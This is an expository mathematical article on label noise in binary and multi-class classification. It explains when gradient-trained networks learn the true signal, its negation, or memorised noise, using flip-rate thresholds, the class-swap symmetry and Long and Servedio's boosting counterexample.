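# Does gradient descent on mislabelled data learn the true signal or its negation?

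## Mislabelled data and the three things a network can learn from it

Supervised learning fits a model to examples labelled by people or automated systems, and some of those labels are usually wrong. With only two classes, a wrong label is the opposite of the right one, so each mislabelled example pushes the model towards the negation of the true rule. Does a neural network trained on such data by gradient descent learn the true rule or its negation?

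If the label errors are random, the network moves towards the true signal when fewer than half of the labels are wrong and towards its negation when more than half are, because the more numerous examples outweigh the rest. If the signal is weak relative to the rest of the input and there are few examples, the network can instead fit every training label by memorising individual examples, and then it does little better than chance on new ones. If the errors follow a rule, the network can learn that rule as well.

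*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failures and deliberate manipulation among the usual causes. Most of the theory starts from a simpler model called random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988. In this model, a biased coin decides whether to flip each label, separately for each example and regardless of its content.

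### Labels, loss and gradient descent

Binary classification sorts inputs into two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, which might be photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. Each training example has a true label $y$ and an observed label $\tilde y$, but training uses only $\tilde y$. The flip rate $p$ is the probability that $\tilde y = -y$. An example is clean if its two labels agree and mislabelled if they differ.

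The network turns an input $x$ into a number $f(x)$, whose sign is the prediction. The product $\tilde y f(x)$, the margin, is positive when the prediction agrees with the observed label. Logistic loss converts a margin $z$ into a penalty,

$$\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}),$$

which is large for negative margins and shrinks towards zero for large positive ones. Gradient descent lowers the average penalty in small steps: at each step it computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

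Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its loss weight, which is the slope of the loss at its margin, $|\ell'(z)| = 1/(1+e^{z})$. The loss weight is one half at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and about 0.95 at $-3$, so a badly fitted example at $-3$ contributes about twenty times as much as a well fitted one at 3. A network that has learned the true rule fits its mislabelled examples badly, so a small minority of them has more influence on training than its number suggests.

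### The two-patch model

Much of the theory uses a deliberately simple kind of data. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed a version without label errors, and Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added the flips. The inspiration is image data, where only some patches of a picture bear on its class. Here an input has just two patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, which arise as follows:

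1. A fair coin picks the true label $y$.
2. The observed label $\tilde y$ becomes $-y$ with probability $p$, and stays equal to $y$ otherwise.
3. One patch, chosen at random, is $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector shared by all examples.
4. The other patch is $\xi$, which consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The vector $\mu$ is the signal. The signal patch is $y\mu$ rather than $\tilde y\mu$ because a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. The literature uses "noise" for both the wrong labels and the random patch $\xi$, so here $\xi$ is always "input noise". A Gaussian patch has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the natural measure of how far the signal stands out is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues,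 2025) simulates a signal of length 20 with input noise of $\sigma = 1$ in 2,000 dimensions. The noise patch is then about 45 long, and the SNR is 0.45.

Both Kou and colleagues and Han and colleagues train a two-layer network with $m$ neurons for class $+1$ and $m$ for class $-1$. A neuron has a weight vector $w$. It takes the inner product of $w$ with each patch, replaces negative results by zero (this operation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit) and adds the two numbers. The network's output is the average over the $+1$ neurons minus the average over the $-1$ neurons:

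$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=\pm1} j \sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{j,r}\cdot y\mu) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{j,r}\cdot \xi)\Big].$$

Training changes only the vectors $w_{j,r}$, which start at small random values.

### What training adds to a neuron

For a neuron of class $j$, one step of gradient descent on $n$ examples is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\ell'_i|\,\Big(a_i\, j\,\tilde y_i y_i\,\mu + b_i\, j\,\tilde y_i\,\xi_i\Big).$$

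Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 or 0 according to whether the neuron is active on the signal patch and on the noise patch of example $i$. Every term in the sum is a multiple of $\mu$ or of one particular $\xi_i$. So however long training runs, the weights always split into a starting value, a signal part and a memorised part:

$$w_{j,r}^{(t)} = w_{j,r}^{(0)} + j\,\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

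This is the signal-noise decomposition that Cao and colleagues used, and it lets us study training by tracking a few coefficients. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ measures how far the neuron has moved along the true direction. Because of the factor $j$, a positive $\gamma$ means that a $+1$ neuron has moved towards $\mu$ or a $-1$ neuron towards $-\mu$, which is the correct direction in either case. The memorisation coefficient $\rho_i$ measures how far the neuron has moved along the input noise of example $i$.

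Dividing by the squared lengths makes $\gamma$ and $\rho_i$ roughly equal to the change in the neuron's inner product with $j\mu$ and with $\xi_i$. This approximation is good enough because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two noise patches is typically about 0.02.

The trouble comes from the product $\tilde y_i y_i$ in the signal term, which is $+1$ for a clean example and $-1$ for a mislabelled one. Clean examples therefore raise $\gamma$ and mislabelled examples lower it. The noise term contains no such product, so neurons of the observed class move towards $\xi_i$ whether the label is right or wrong. Every example affects the same $\gamma$, while almost only example $i$ affects $\rho_i$.

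Kou and colleagues put the worry plainly: flipped labels may "trick the learner into capturing the adversarial signal", meaning $-\mu$. (They go on to prove that $\gamma$ grows anyway in their setting, provided that $p$ is below a small constant.)

### Two ways to fit one wrong label

A mislabelled example with $y = +1$ and $\tilde y = -1$ has patches $\mu$ and $\xi$, and its loss falls as $f$ becomes more negative. The $-1$ neurons can start responding to $\mu$, which makes $\gamma$ negative and means the network learns the flipped signal. They can instead start responding to this example's $\xi$, which makes $\rho$ large and leaves the learned signal unchanged.

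Han and colleagues proved a formula for the trade-off that is exact up to a small constant. With coefficients averaged over neurons, the margin is about $\rho + \gamma$ for a clean example and about $\rho - \gamma$ for a mislabelled one. Their result covers training in which $\gamma$ stays positive, but the same arithmetic works for negative values if all neurons share one value of $\gamma$. For example, a network with $\gamma = 2$ fits the wrong label only once $\rho$ exceeds 2, while a network with $\gamma = -3$ fits it without memorisation.

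These routes are interchangeable for example $i$, but not for the others. Lowering $\gamma$ by one unit reduces the margin of every clean example by one unit, whereas raising $\rho_i$ affects almost nothing except example $i$. In a related linear model, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, call the random part of the input a barcode. It carries no information about the class, but it identifies the individual example, so a network can associate it with a wrong label.

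It might seem that the damage to the clean examples rules out the flipped signal whenever mislabelled examples are a minority. It doesn't, at least not by itself, because a network with enough capacity can memorise the clean examples too. Each row of the table below gives every training example, clean or mislabelled, a margin of 3 and hence a loss of about 0.05. (The numbers are illustrative; they ignore the starting weights and assume a dimension much larger than the number of examples.)

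| What dominates | $\gamma$ | $\rho$ on clean examples | $\rho$ on mislabelled examples | Error on new examples, by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signal | 2 | 1 | 5 | near 0 |
| Flipped signal | −2 | 5 | 1 | near 1 |
| Memorised noise | 0 | 3 | 3 | near 0.5 |

These networks have the same training loss and fit every training label, but they differ on new examples. Each new example has a fresh $\xi$ that is almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones, so the memorised part of the weights contributes only a small random response. If $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh that response, it determines the prediction.

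That comparison defines the three outcomes. If $\gamma$ outweighs the response to fresh input noise, the true signal dominates when $\gamma$ is positive and the flipped signal dominates when $\gamma$ is negative. If the noise response outweighs $\gamma$, memorised noise dominates, whatever the sign of $\gamma$. A network can therefore move in the right direction and still be useless, because the noise's overlaps with hundreds of memorised patches can add up to more than a weak signal, even though each overlap is tiny.

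Training loss cannot distinguish between the rows of the table, so the answer depends on the path gradient descent takes from its small random start. A network can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still predict well. This overfitting is benign if test error stays near the best possible, and harmful if test error ends well above that. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that two-layer networks can overfit benignly on a kind of high-dimensional data even when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, as long as the corrupted fraction is small. Kou and colleagues proved that both benign and harmful overfitting occur in the two-patch model, depending on signal strength, sample size and dimension.

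Practical networks also learn a mixture of general signal and memorised errors. Bernstein and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a 20-layer network until it fitted every label. The network still classified about 73% of the test images correctly. The researchers then reduced some of its layers to the weight directions that most affect its outputs. The reduced network predicted the true classes of the mislabelled images well above chance, so the original network had retained some information about them. The mixture also changes during training. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a network trained with 20% of its labels corrupted predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data, but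 later memorised nearly all of the wrong labels.

### Reading the outcome from test error

Clean test error is the error rate on new examples judged by their true labels. Often the true labels are unavailable, and the test labels are flipped at the same rate as the training labels. The error rate measured against these test labels is the noisy test error. A simple formula relates the two error rates.

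Let $e$ be the clean test error. A prediction disagrees with the observed label in exactly two cases. Either the prediction is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability $(1-p)e$, or the prediction is right and the label is flipped, which has probability $p(1-e)$. (When the prediction is wrong and the label is flipped too, they agree.) Adding the two gives

$$\text{noisy test error} = (1-p)e + p(1-e) = p + (1-2p)\,e.$$

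Diochnos credits the result to Angluin and Laird, and Kou and colleagues use it to turn the analysis of noisy test error into an analysis of $e$. At $p = 0.1$ it becomes $0.1 + 0.8e$:

| What dominates | Clean test error | Noisy test error at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True signal | 0 | 0.1 |
| Memorised noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipped signal | 1 | 0.9 |

A perfect classifier therefore has a noisy test error of 0.1, and no classifier can reliably do better, because the remaining disagreements are errors in the test labels. In one simulation with $p = 0.1$, 20 training examples, 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, Kou and colleagues found that the noisy test error settled at 0.1 while the training loss went to zero. The network fitted its wrong labels and still learned the true signal about as well as possible. A noisy error of 0.2 at the same flip rate corresponds to a clean error of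 $(0.2-0.1)/0.8$, or 12.5%.

An error near one half, as in the middle row, means that the network has no usable signal, not that it has learned the signal backwards or is halfway to doing so. A network that has learned the flipped signal is highly informative, because swapping its two outputs would reduce its clean error from 1 to 0, while the same swap would leave an error of one half unchanged. Only an error clearly above one half is evidence of reversal. On 1,000 test examples, the error rate of random guessing has a standard error of about 0.016, so a measured error of 0.52 is within normal sampling variation and is not evidence of reversal.

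The formula becomes less useful as $p$ approaches one half, because the noisy errors for the three outcomes get closer together. At $p = 0.45$ they are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and at exactly one half every classifier has the same noisy error. The formula also assumes that flips are unrelated to whether the classifier is right. If labellers and the network make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, as might well happen with the letters in the document benchmark, the formula gives the wrong clean error.

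For $c$ classes with label errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a noisy error of $p + \left(1 - \frac{pc}{c-1}\right)e$, which reduces to the formula above when $c = 2$. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error of 0.9 against either the true or the noisy labels, so an error rate that would indicate a reversed signal in a two-class problem can be due to chance on CIFAR-10.

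## How the flip rate separates the truth from its negation

In the two-patch model, a signal $\mu$ with a flip rate of 10% produces the same data as a signal $-\mu$ with a flip rate of 90%, so no learner can tell them apart. The condition that fewer than half of the labels are wrong is therefore an assumption about the labeller that the data cannot confirm.

### The swap symmetry

The proof only renames the classes. Take data with signal $\mu$ and flip rate $p$, and define $y' = -y$ and $\mu' = -\mu$. Then:

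1. $y'$ is a fair coin, just as $y$ is.
2. The signal patch is $y\mu = y'\mu'$, so the inputs stay the same.
3. The input noise $\xi$ is independent of the class, so the renaming doesn't touch it.
4. The observed label differs from $y'$ exactly when it agrees with $y$, which happens with probability $1-p$.

The pairs $(x, \tilde y)$ can be described equally well as data with signal $\mu$ and flip rate $p$ or as data with signal $-\mu$ and flip rate $1-p$. A training procedure uses only these pairs, so it produces the same networks under either description. The true labels are opposite under the two descriptions, so a network with clean test error $e$ under one has clean test error $1-e$ under the other. If a learner reaches 2% clean test error at $p = 0.1$ whether the signal is $\mu$ or $-\mu$, it must reach 98% at $p = 0.9$.

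The same argument applies to any two-class problem. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, point out that one can swap the classes, replace the error rates by their complements, and leave the observed labels unchanged. They rule out this second solution by assuming that, on average, most labels are correct. Angluin and Laird had likewise restricted their flip rate to below one half. Diochnos adds that many learning algorithms need an upper bound on the flip rate, and shows how to estimate one from data. But in a model where $-\mu$ is as plausible as $\mu$, no such estimate can distinguish a flip rate of 0.1 from one of 0.9 without assuming that most labels are correct. Outside information, such as one example with a trusted label, would also distinguish them, provided the signal is visible in that example.

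When $p$ exceeds one half, a stronger signal does not help a learner find $\mu$ rather than $-\mu$. The signal patches sit at two points, $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. A longer $\mu$ makes these points easier to distinguish, and a clustering algorithm could find both without any labels, but only the labels indicate which point belongs to class $+1$. At $p = 0.9$, a stronger signal therefore makes the learner more reliably wrong. At $p = 1$, every label is wrong, and training is equivalent to training on clean data for $-\mu$. At $p = 1/2$, the labels are independent of the inputs, so no amount of data can show which point belongs to which class.

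The formula for expected noisy test error, $p + (1-2p)e$, has the same turning point. When $p$ is below one half, noisy error rises with clean error $e$, so the classifier with the lower clean error also has the lower expected noisy error. Diochnos explains that minimising errors on the noisy labels works because this ordering is preserved. At $p = 0.4$, two classifiers with clean errors of 0.1 and 0.3 have expected noisy errors of 0.42 and 0.46. At $p = 0.6$, the order reverses, with expected noisy errors of 0.58 and 0.54.

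### Unequal flip rates

Labellers often make more mistakes on one class than on the other. Write $\tau_+$ for the probability that a true $+1$ gets the label $-1$, and $\tau_-$ for the probability that a true $-1$ gets the label $+1$. An input receives the observed label $+1$ if it is positive and its label survives, or if it is negative and its label flips:

$$P(\tilde y = +1 \mid x) = (1-\tau_+)\,P(y=+1 \mid x) + \tau_-\,\big(1 - P(y=+1\mid x)\big).$$

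Collecting terms gives

$$P(\tilde y = +1 \mid x) = \tau_- + J\,P(y=+1 \mid x), \qquad J = 1 - \tau_+ - \tau_-.$$

The slope $J$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of how informative a yes-or-no test is. It equals 1 for a perfect labeller. A labeller who ignores the input and answers $+1$ three times in ten has $\tau_+ = 0.7$ and $\tau_- = 0.3$, and so $J = 0$. With equal flip rates $J = 1 - 2p$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is below one half. The swap from the previous section turns the rates $(\tau_+, \tau_-)$ into $(1-\tau_-, 1-\tau_+)$ and $J$ into $-J$, so the data again cannot reveal the sign of $J$. (The derivation assumes that errors depend on the true class alone; if they also depend on the input, $J$ can change sign from one region to another.)

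A positive $J$ guarantees that inputs more likely to be positive are also more likely to carry a positive label, but predicting the likelier label for each input can still give poor results. Suppose a screening programme misses 60% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so that $\tau_+ = 0.6$, $\tau_- = 0.1$ and $J = 0.3$. A clearly sick patient then gets a positive label with probability 0.4, and a clearly healthy one with probability 0.1. Both probabilities are below one half, so a classifier that picks the likelier observed label classifies everyone as healthy. If the classes are equally common, this classifier is wrong half the time, even though only 35% of the labels are wrong.

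The direction is right here, and only the threshold is wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cutoff. The correct cutoff on the noisy probability is $(1 - \tau_+ + \tau_-)/2$, which is 0.25 in the example and separates 0.4 from 0.1. Training can apply the same correction by weighting errors on observed positives three times as heavily as errors on observed negatives. The weighted error on noisy labels then equals $J/2$ times the clean error plus a constant, so the two errors rank classifiers in the same order.

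Measures that depend only on ranking don't need the correction. Blanchard and colleagues show that the optimal tests for clean and noisy data have the same curve of true positives against false positives, but with different thresholds. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) relies on the related result that the classifier that best ranks positives above negatives on corrupted labels is also the best on clean ones. If the corruption is bad enough to invert the labels, one must flip the classifier's answers.

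A network that predicts the sign of $f(x)$ has a fixed cutoff, which matters in the two-patch model. A neuron whose random starting weights respond to $+\mu$ is active only on the signal patches of positive examples. At the start of training, when all loss weights are about equal, its signal coefficient therefore moves in proportion to $1 - 2\tau_+$, which is $-0.2$ in the screening example even though $J$ is positive. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* rules this case out by requiring both flip rates to be below one half, a stricter condition than $J > 0$. In other settings the sign of $J$ alone determines the outcome, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* for language models that learn from unreliable rewards.

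### More than two classes

With $N$ classes the true label no longer needs a majority. It only needs to be the most common label. If errors occur at rate $p$ and spread evenly over the $N-1$ wrong classes, each wrong class receives a share $p/(N-1)$, and the true class stays ahead as long as

$$1 - p > \frac{p}{N-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With ten classes, the threshold is an error rate of 90%. At 80%, the true class still gets 20% of the labels, while each wrong class gets about 9%.

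The true label can stop being the most common one at a lower error rate if all the errors go to one fixed class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* gives the example of wolves mislabelled as dogs. Once more than half of the wolves are labelled "dog", dog is the most common label for a wolf, however many other classes there are. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen and Singh, 2022) puts the tipping point for ten classes at 90% for uniform errors but as low as 50% for errors that depend on the class.

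Reversal also differs between the two cases. If each class is always relabelled as one particular wrong class, and no two classes get the same wrong label, a network can learn the true rule perfectly but under the wrong names. If errors spread evenly at a rate above the threshold, the true class becomes the least common label. The network then gives the true class its lowest score and doesn't favor any particular wrong class.

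*Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the thresholds in simulation. Logistic regression on two overlapping Gaussian clouds stayed close to its best possible accuracy until the error rate neared 0.5, then dropped sharply. A small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, did the same near 0.9. The paper also proved that, when the input determines the true class, the "most common label" rule holds as long as each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other. When some inputs are ambiguous, only evenly spread errors are safe in general. For example, if an input belongs to class A with probability 0.5, to B with 0.4 and to C with 0.1, and 30% of A's labels turn into B, then B becomes the most likely label for that input, with probability 0.55 against 0.35 for A, even though class A keeps 70% of its labels.

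All these thresholds assume unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learner. Under these assumptions, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that a learner can reach the best possible accuracy with two classes for any flip rate up to one half. With little data or a restricted learner, training can fail to recover the true signal even when most labels are correct.

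### Small samples

A flip rate below one half makes a correct majority likely in any sample, but not certain. With 20 labels and $p = 0.4$, the number of wrong labels has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. More than half of the labels are wrong in about 13% of samples, and exactly half are wrong in another 12%. With 200 labels at the same flip rate, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.2%. With 20 labels and $p = 0.1$, that chance is less than one in a million.

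Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, shows what sets the scale. The probability that at least half of $n$ labels are wrong is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(1-2p)^2\right).$$

Pushing this bound below 1% takes about 15 labels at $p = 0.1$, 230 at $p = 0.4$, and 23,000 at $p = 0.49$. Halving the distance between $p$ and one half quadruples the number of labels needed.

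When most labels in a sample happen to be wrong, the swap symmetry applies to the sample itself. Twenty examples with signal $\mu$ and 11 wrong labels are also twenty examples with signal $-\mu$ and 9 wrong labels. A learner that selects the signal that implies fewer errors will choose $-\mu$, and nothing in the data favors $\mu$ instead.

### Long and Servedio's counterexample

A restricted learner can fail even with unlimited data. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) constructed a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Randomly flipping its labels at any rate between zero and one half reduces a classifier trained with a standard objective to 50% accuracy. Long and Servedio were studying boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Their theorem covers every smooth convex loss, including logistic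 loss, that never increases with the margin, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins.

The dataset has four examples in the plane, all with true label $+1$, and depends on a small number $s$:

- one "large margin" example at $(1, 0)$;
- one "puller" at $(s, 5s)$;
- two identical "penalizers" at $(s, -s)$.

The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights $(1, 0)$ classify all four examples correctly, since every first coordinate is positive. Each label is then flipped with probability $p$, and the weights are chosen to minimise the expected loss. For every loss in the class and every $p$, there is an $s$ below $1/6$ at which the chosen weights misclassify both penalizers.

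With logistic loss, $p = 0.1$ and $s = 0.02$, the best weights are about $(2.45, 9.27)$. The table compares them with the best weights that use only the first coordinate.

| Example | Copies | Score with weights (2.49, 0) | Score with weights (2.45, 9.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin (1, 0) | 1 | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Puller (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Penalizer (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
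| Average expected loss | | 0.587 | 0.561 |

One in ten copies of the large margin example carries the label $-1$, and the loss on those copies grows with $w_1$, so $w_1$ has to stay near 2.5. At that size, $w_1$ gives the other three examples scores of only 0.05, because their first coordinates are tiny. Raising $w_2$ is the most efficient way to reduce their combined loss, since it adds five units to the puller's score for every unit it takes from each of the two penalizers. At the optimum, $w_2$ is large enough that both penalizers are misclassified. Raising $w_1$ to 9.3 would put them back on the boundary and reduce the total loss on the three small examples by about 0.14, but it would increase the loss on the large margin example from 0.33 to 0.93.

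In the two-patch model, by contrast, every input contains the same signal at the same strength, and the rest of the input is random. Here the reliable feature is fifty times stronger in one example than in the others, and the second coordinate, instead of being random, points towards the correct class on average but against it in half of the examples. Two dimensions are also too few to memorise the wrong labels.

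The weight on the reliable coordinate is positive, as it should be, and the classifier is right about two of the examples, so the failure isn't a reversal either. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that a correct majority is enough for accuracy, but it leaves open whether a correct majority determines the sign of what a network learns.

Long and Servedio showed that stopping early doesn't help in general, because on a rotated copy of the data the first boosting step already leads to the bad solution. A preset cap on the total size of the weights fails on a similar dataset. They also tried a larger version with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote over the features classifies every example correctly before the flips, but three common boosting algorithms had average training errors between 27% and 33%.

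### Robust losses and richer models

One response was to change the loss. In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" loss, $1 - z$ for a margin $z$, which falls outside the theorem because it keeps decreasing below zero. Its slope is the same everywhere, so every example has the same loss weight. For a true label $y$ and random flips, the expected loss is

$$1 - (1-2p)\,y f(x).$$

Flips shrink the useful term by a factor of $1-2p$ and change nothing else, so if the length of the weight vector is bounded, the minimiser is the same as on clean data. The minimiser points in the direction of the average of $yx$, which is proportional to $(1+3s, 3s)$ for the four examples above. The penalizers then get a positive score, and the classifier is right on all four examples.

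However, this average can be a poor classifier to begin with. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) replied with another separable dataset, on which the unhinged loss misclassifies half of the data with no labels flipped. The loss's robustness means only that flips don't make the classifier worse. They note, though, that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

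Another option is a non-convex loss that levels off for very negative margins, so that a flipped copy of the large-margin example adds only a bounded amount to the total loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental support for BrownBoost, an algorithm of this type.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argued that the loss was never the main problem. At $p = 0.1$, the best prediction for each of the four examples is "positive with probability 0.9", which corresponds to a score of about 2.2 everywhere. No pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ can produce equal scores at $(1,0)$, $(s,5s)$ and $(s,-s)$. The linear model has to trade the examples off against each other, and it is this trade that sacrifices the penalizers. Mansour and colleagues kept the convex losses and changed the model: decision trees and nearest-neighbour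 classifiers reached the best possible prediction on the same data. Long and Servedio had themselves noted in 2010 that boosters which build branching programs, a relative of decision trees, can tolerate random flips. (A constant term would also repair the linear model on these four examples, because all of them are positive. Adding a mirror-image negative example for each one removes that way out.)

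Mansour and colleagues also found a case closer to a true reversal. They extended the negative result to losses that treat the two classes differently. With such a loss and enough flipped labels, though still fewer than half, the best linear classifier can be wrong on more than half of the examples.

For neural networks, the counterexample therefore shows a risk from limited capacity as well as from noise. A wide enough two-layer ReLU network can give the three positions separate scores, so it does not have to make the linear model's trade-off.

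## Signal strength in the first step of training

On data like the two-patch model's, a linear classifier does not face the trade-off in Long and Servedio's counterexample, and the flip rate determines whether it tends to move toward the true signal or its negation. Signal strength still matters, because a very weak signal can disappear in the input noise even when nearly all the labels are right.

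One gradient step in a linear model is simple enough to calculate by hand and gives a rough idea of how much signal is enough. The calculation is an illustration, not a theorem about networks, although several published results on trained classifiers lead to the same formulas.

### The first step is an average

Add the two patches of the earlier model into a single vector, so that $x = y\mu + \xi$, and let the model be $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $w$ starting at zero. Every margin is then zero, and every example has a loss weight of one half, whether its label is right or wrong. The first step moves the weights from zero to

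$$\frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde y_i x_i .$$

Predictions depend only on the sign of $w\cdot x$, so the factor $\eta/2$ makes no difference to them, and we can take $w$ to be the plain average of $\tilde y_i x_i$. (The unhinged loss leads to the same direction.)

Each term of the average is $\tilde y_i y_i\,\mu + \tilde y_i\xi_i$. Let $q$ be the fraction of the $n$ labels that are actually wrong, which for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 100$ is usually between 0.07 and 0.13. The clean examples contribute $+\mu$ and the mislabelled ones $-\mu$, which leaves $(1-2q)\mu$. The noise terms don't cancel in this way. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so multiplying $\xi_i$ by $-1$ doesn't change its distribution, and the average of $n$ such vectors has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in every dimension whatever the labels are. Hence

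$$w = (1-2q)\,\mu + z, \qquad z \sim N\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2}{n} I_d\right).$$

Flips shrink the signal part of $w$ and leave the noise part unchanged. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) explains the factor $1-2q$ by noting that flipping labels at rate $q$ is equivalent to replacing a fraction $2q$ of them with coin tosses, half of which are correct by chance. At a flip rate of 10%, 80% of the labels are informative and the other 20% contribute nothing on average.

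The same split appears in models trained to completion. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, when the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ are both large and of similar size. Flipping labels at rate $q$ multiplies the model's average score on a class by $1-2q$, but one component of the score's random spread is the same at every flip rate and vanishes only when there are far more examples than dimensions.

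The formula also covers unequal flip rates. If the classes are equally common, $1-2q$ equals Youden's index $J$, so the linear model tends to move in the right direction whenever $J$ is positive. Because the linear model pools both classes, it does so even in the screening example, where some ReLU neurons start in the wrong direction.

### Which way the step points

The weights point towards the true signal if $w\cdot\mu$ is positive. This quantity has mean $(1-2q)\|\mu\|^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\mu\|/\sqrt n$, so

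$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{(1-2q)\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. The sign becomes reliable once $(1-2q)\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|$ is well above $\sigma$. The dimension $d$ doesn't appear, because only the noise along $\mu$ can reverse the sign.

With $n = 100$, $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, a signal of length 0.1 puts the mean 0.8 standard deviations above zero, so the sign is wrong about 21% of the time. This risk would still be 16% if every label were correct, so the wrong labels add only about 5 percentage points. At length 0.3 the risk is below 1%, and at length 1 the mean is eight standard deviations above zero.

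### When the predictions become useful

On a new example, the margin by the true label is $w\cdot\mu + y\,w\cdot\xi$. Once training has fixed $w$, the second term is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the clean test error is

$$e = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right).$$

Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved a more general version of this formula in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*. Their version holds for any linear classifier and allows the noise to be larger in some directions than in others.

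Dimension enters through the length of $w$. The noise part $z$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each of $d$ dimensions, which adds up to

$$\|w\|^2 \approx (1-2q)^2\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

In the example, the noise part is about 10 long, while a signal of length 1 contributes a signal part of only 0.8. When the noise part dominates like this, the square of the ratio inside $\Phi$ is about

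$$\frac{n(1-2q)^2\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

and in many dimensions predictions are useful once this is well above 1. The fourth power arises because signal length counts twice: a longer $\mu$ makes the signal part of $w$ longer, and it also makes the signal in the new example longer.

In the worked example, the clean test error is about 47% at $\|\mu\| = 1$, 24% at 3 and 3% at 5. The result at $\|\mu\| = 1$ is the "memorised noise" outcome, where the first step almost certainly has a positive signal coefficient but the resulting classifier is barely better than chance.

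A wrong sign does very little damage here, because it is a real possibility only for signals so weak that the noise part of the step far outweighs them. At $\|\mu\| = 0.1$, the clean test error stays within about 0.1 percentage points of 50% whether $w\cdot\mu$ is positive or negative. A minority of wrong labels plus bad luck can make $w\cdot\mu$ negative, but in this many dimensions they can't produce a classifier that is reliably wrong.

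A majority of wrong labels can push the error above 50%. With a flip rate of $q = 0.9$ instead of 0.1, the three errors become 53%, 76% and 97%. The flip rate determines whether the error is above or below 50%, and signal strength, together with $n$ and $d$, determines how far it is from 50%.

Dividing the ratio inside $\Phi$ through by $1-2q$ shows that, for both the sign and the test error, $n$ labels with a fraction $q$ wrong are equivalent to $n(1-2q)^2$ correct ones. One hundred labels with 10 wrong are equivalent to 64 correct labels, and with 40 wrong they are equivalent to only 4. At $\|\mu\| = 3$, correcting all 10 wrong labels in the first case would reduce the test error only from 24% to 19%, because most of the error comes from having too few examples for so many dimensions.

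### When a wrong label is memorised at once

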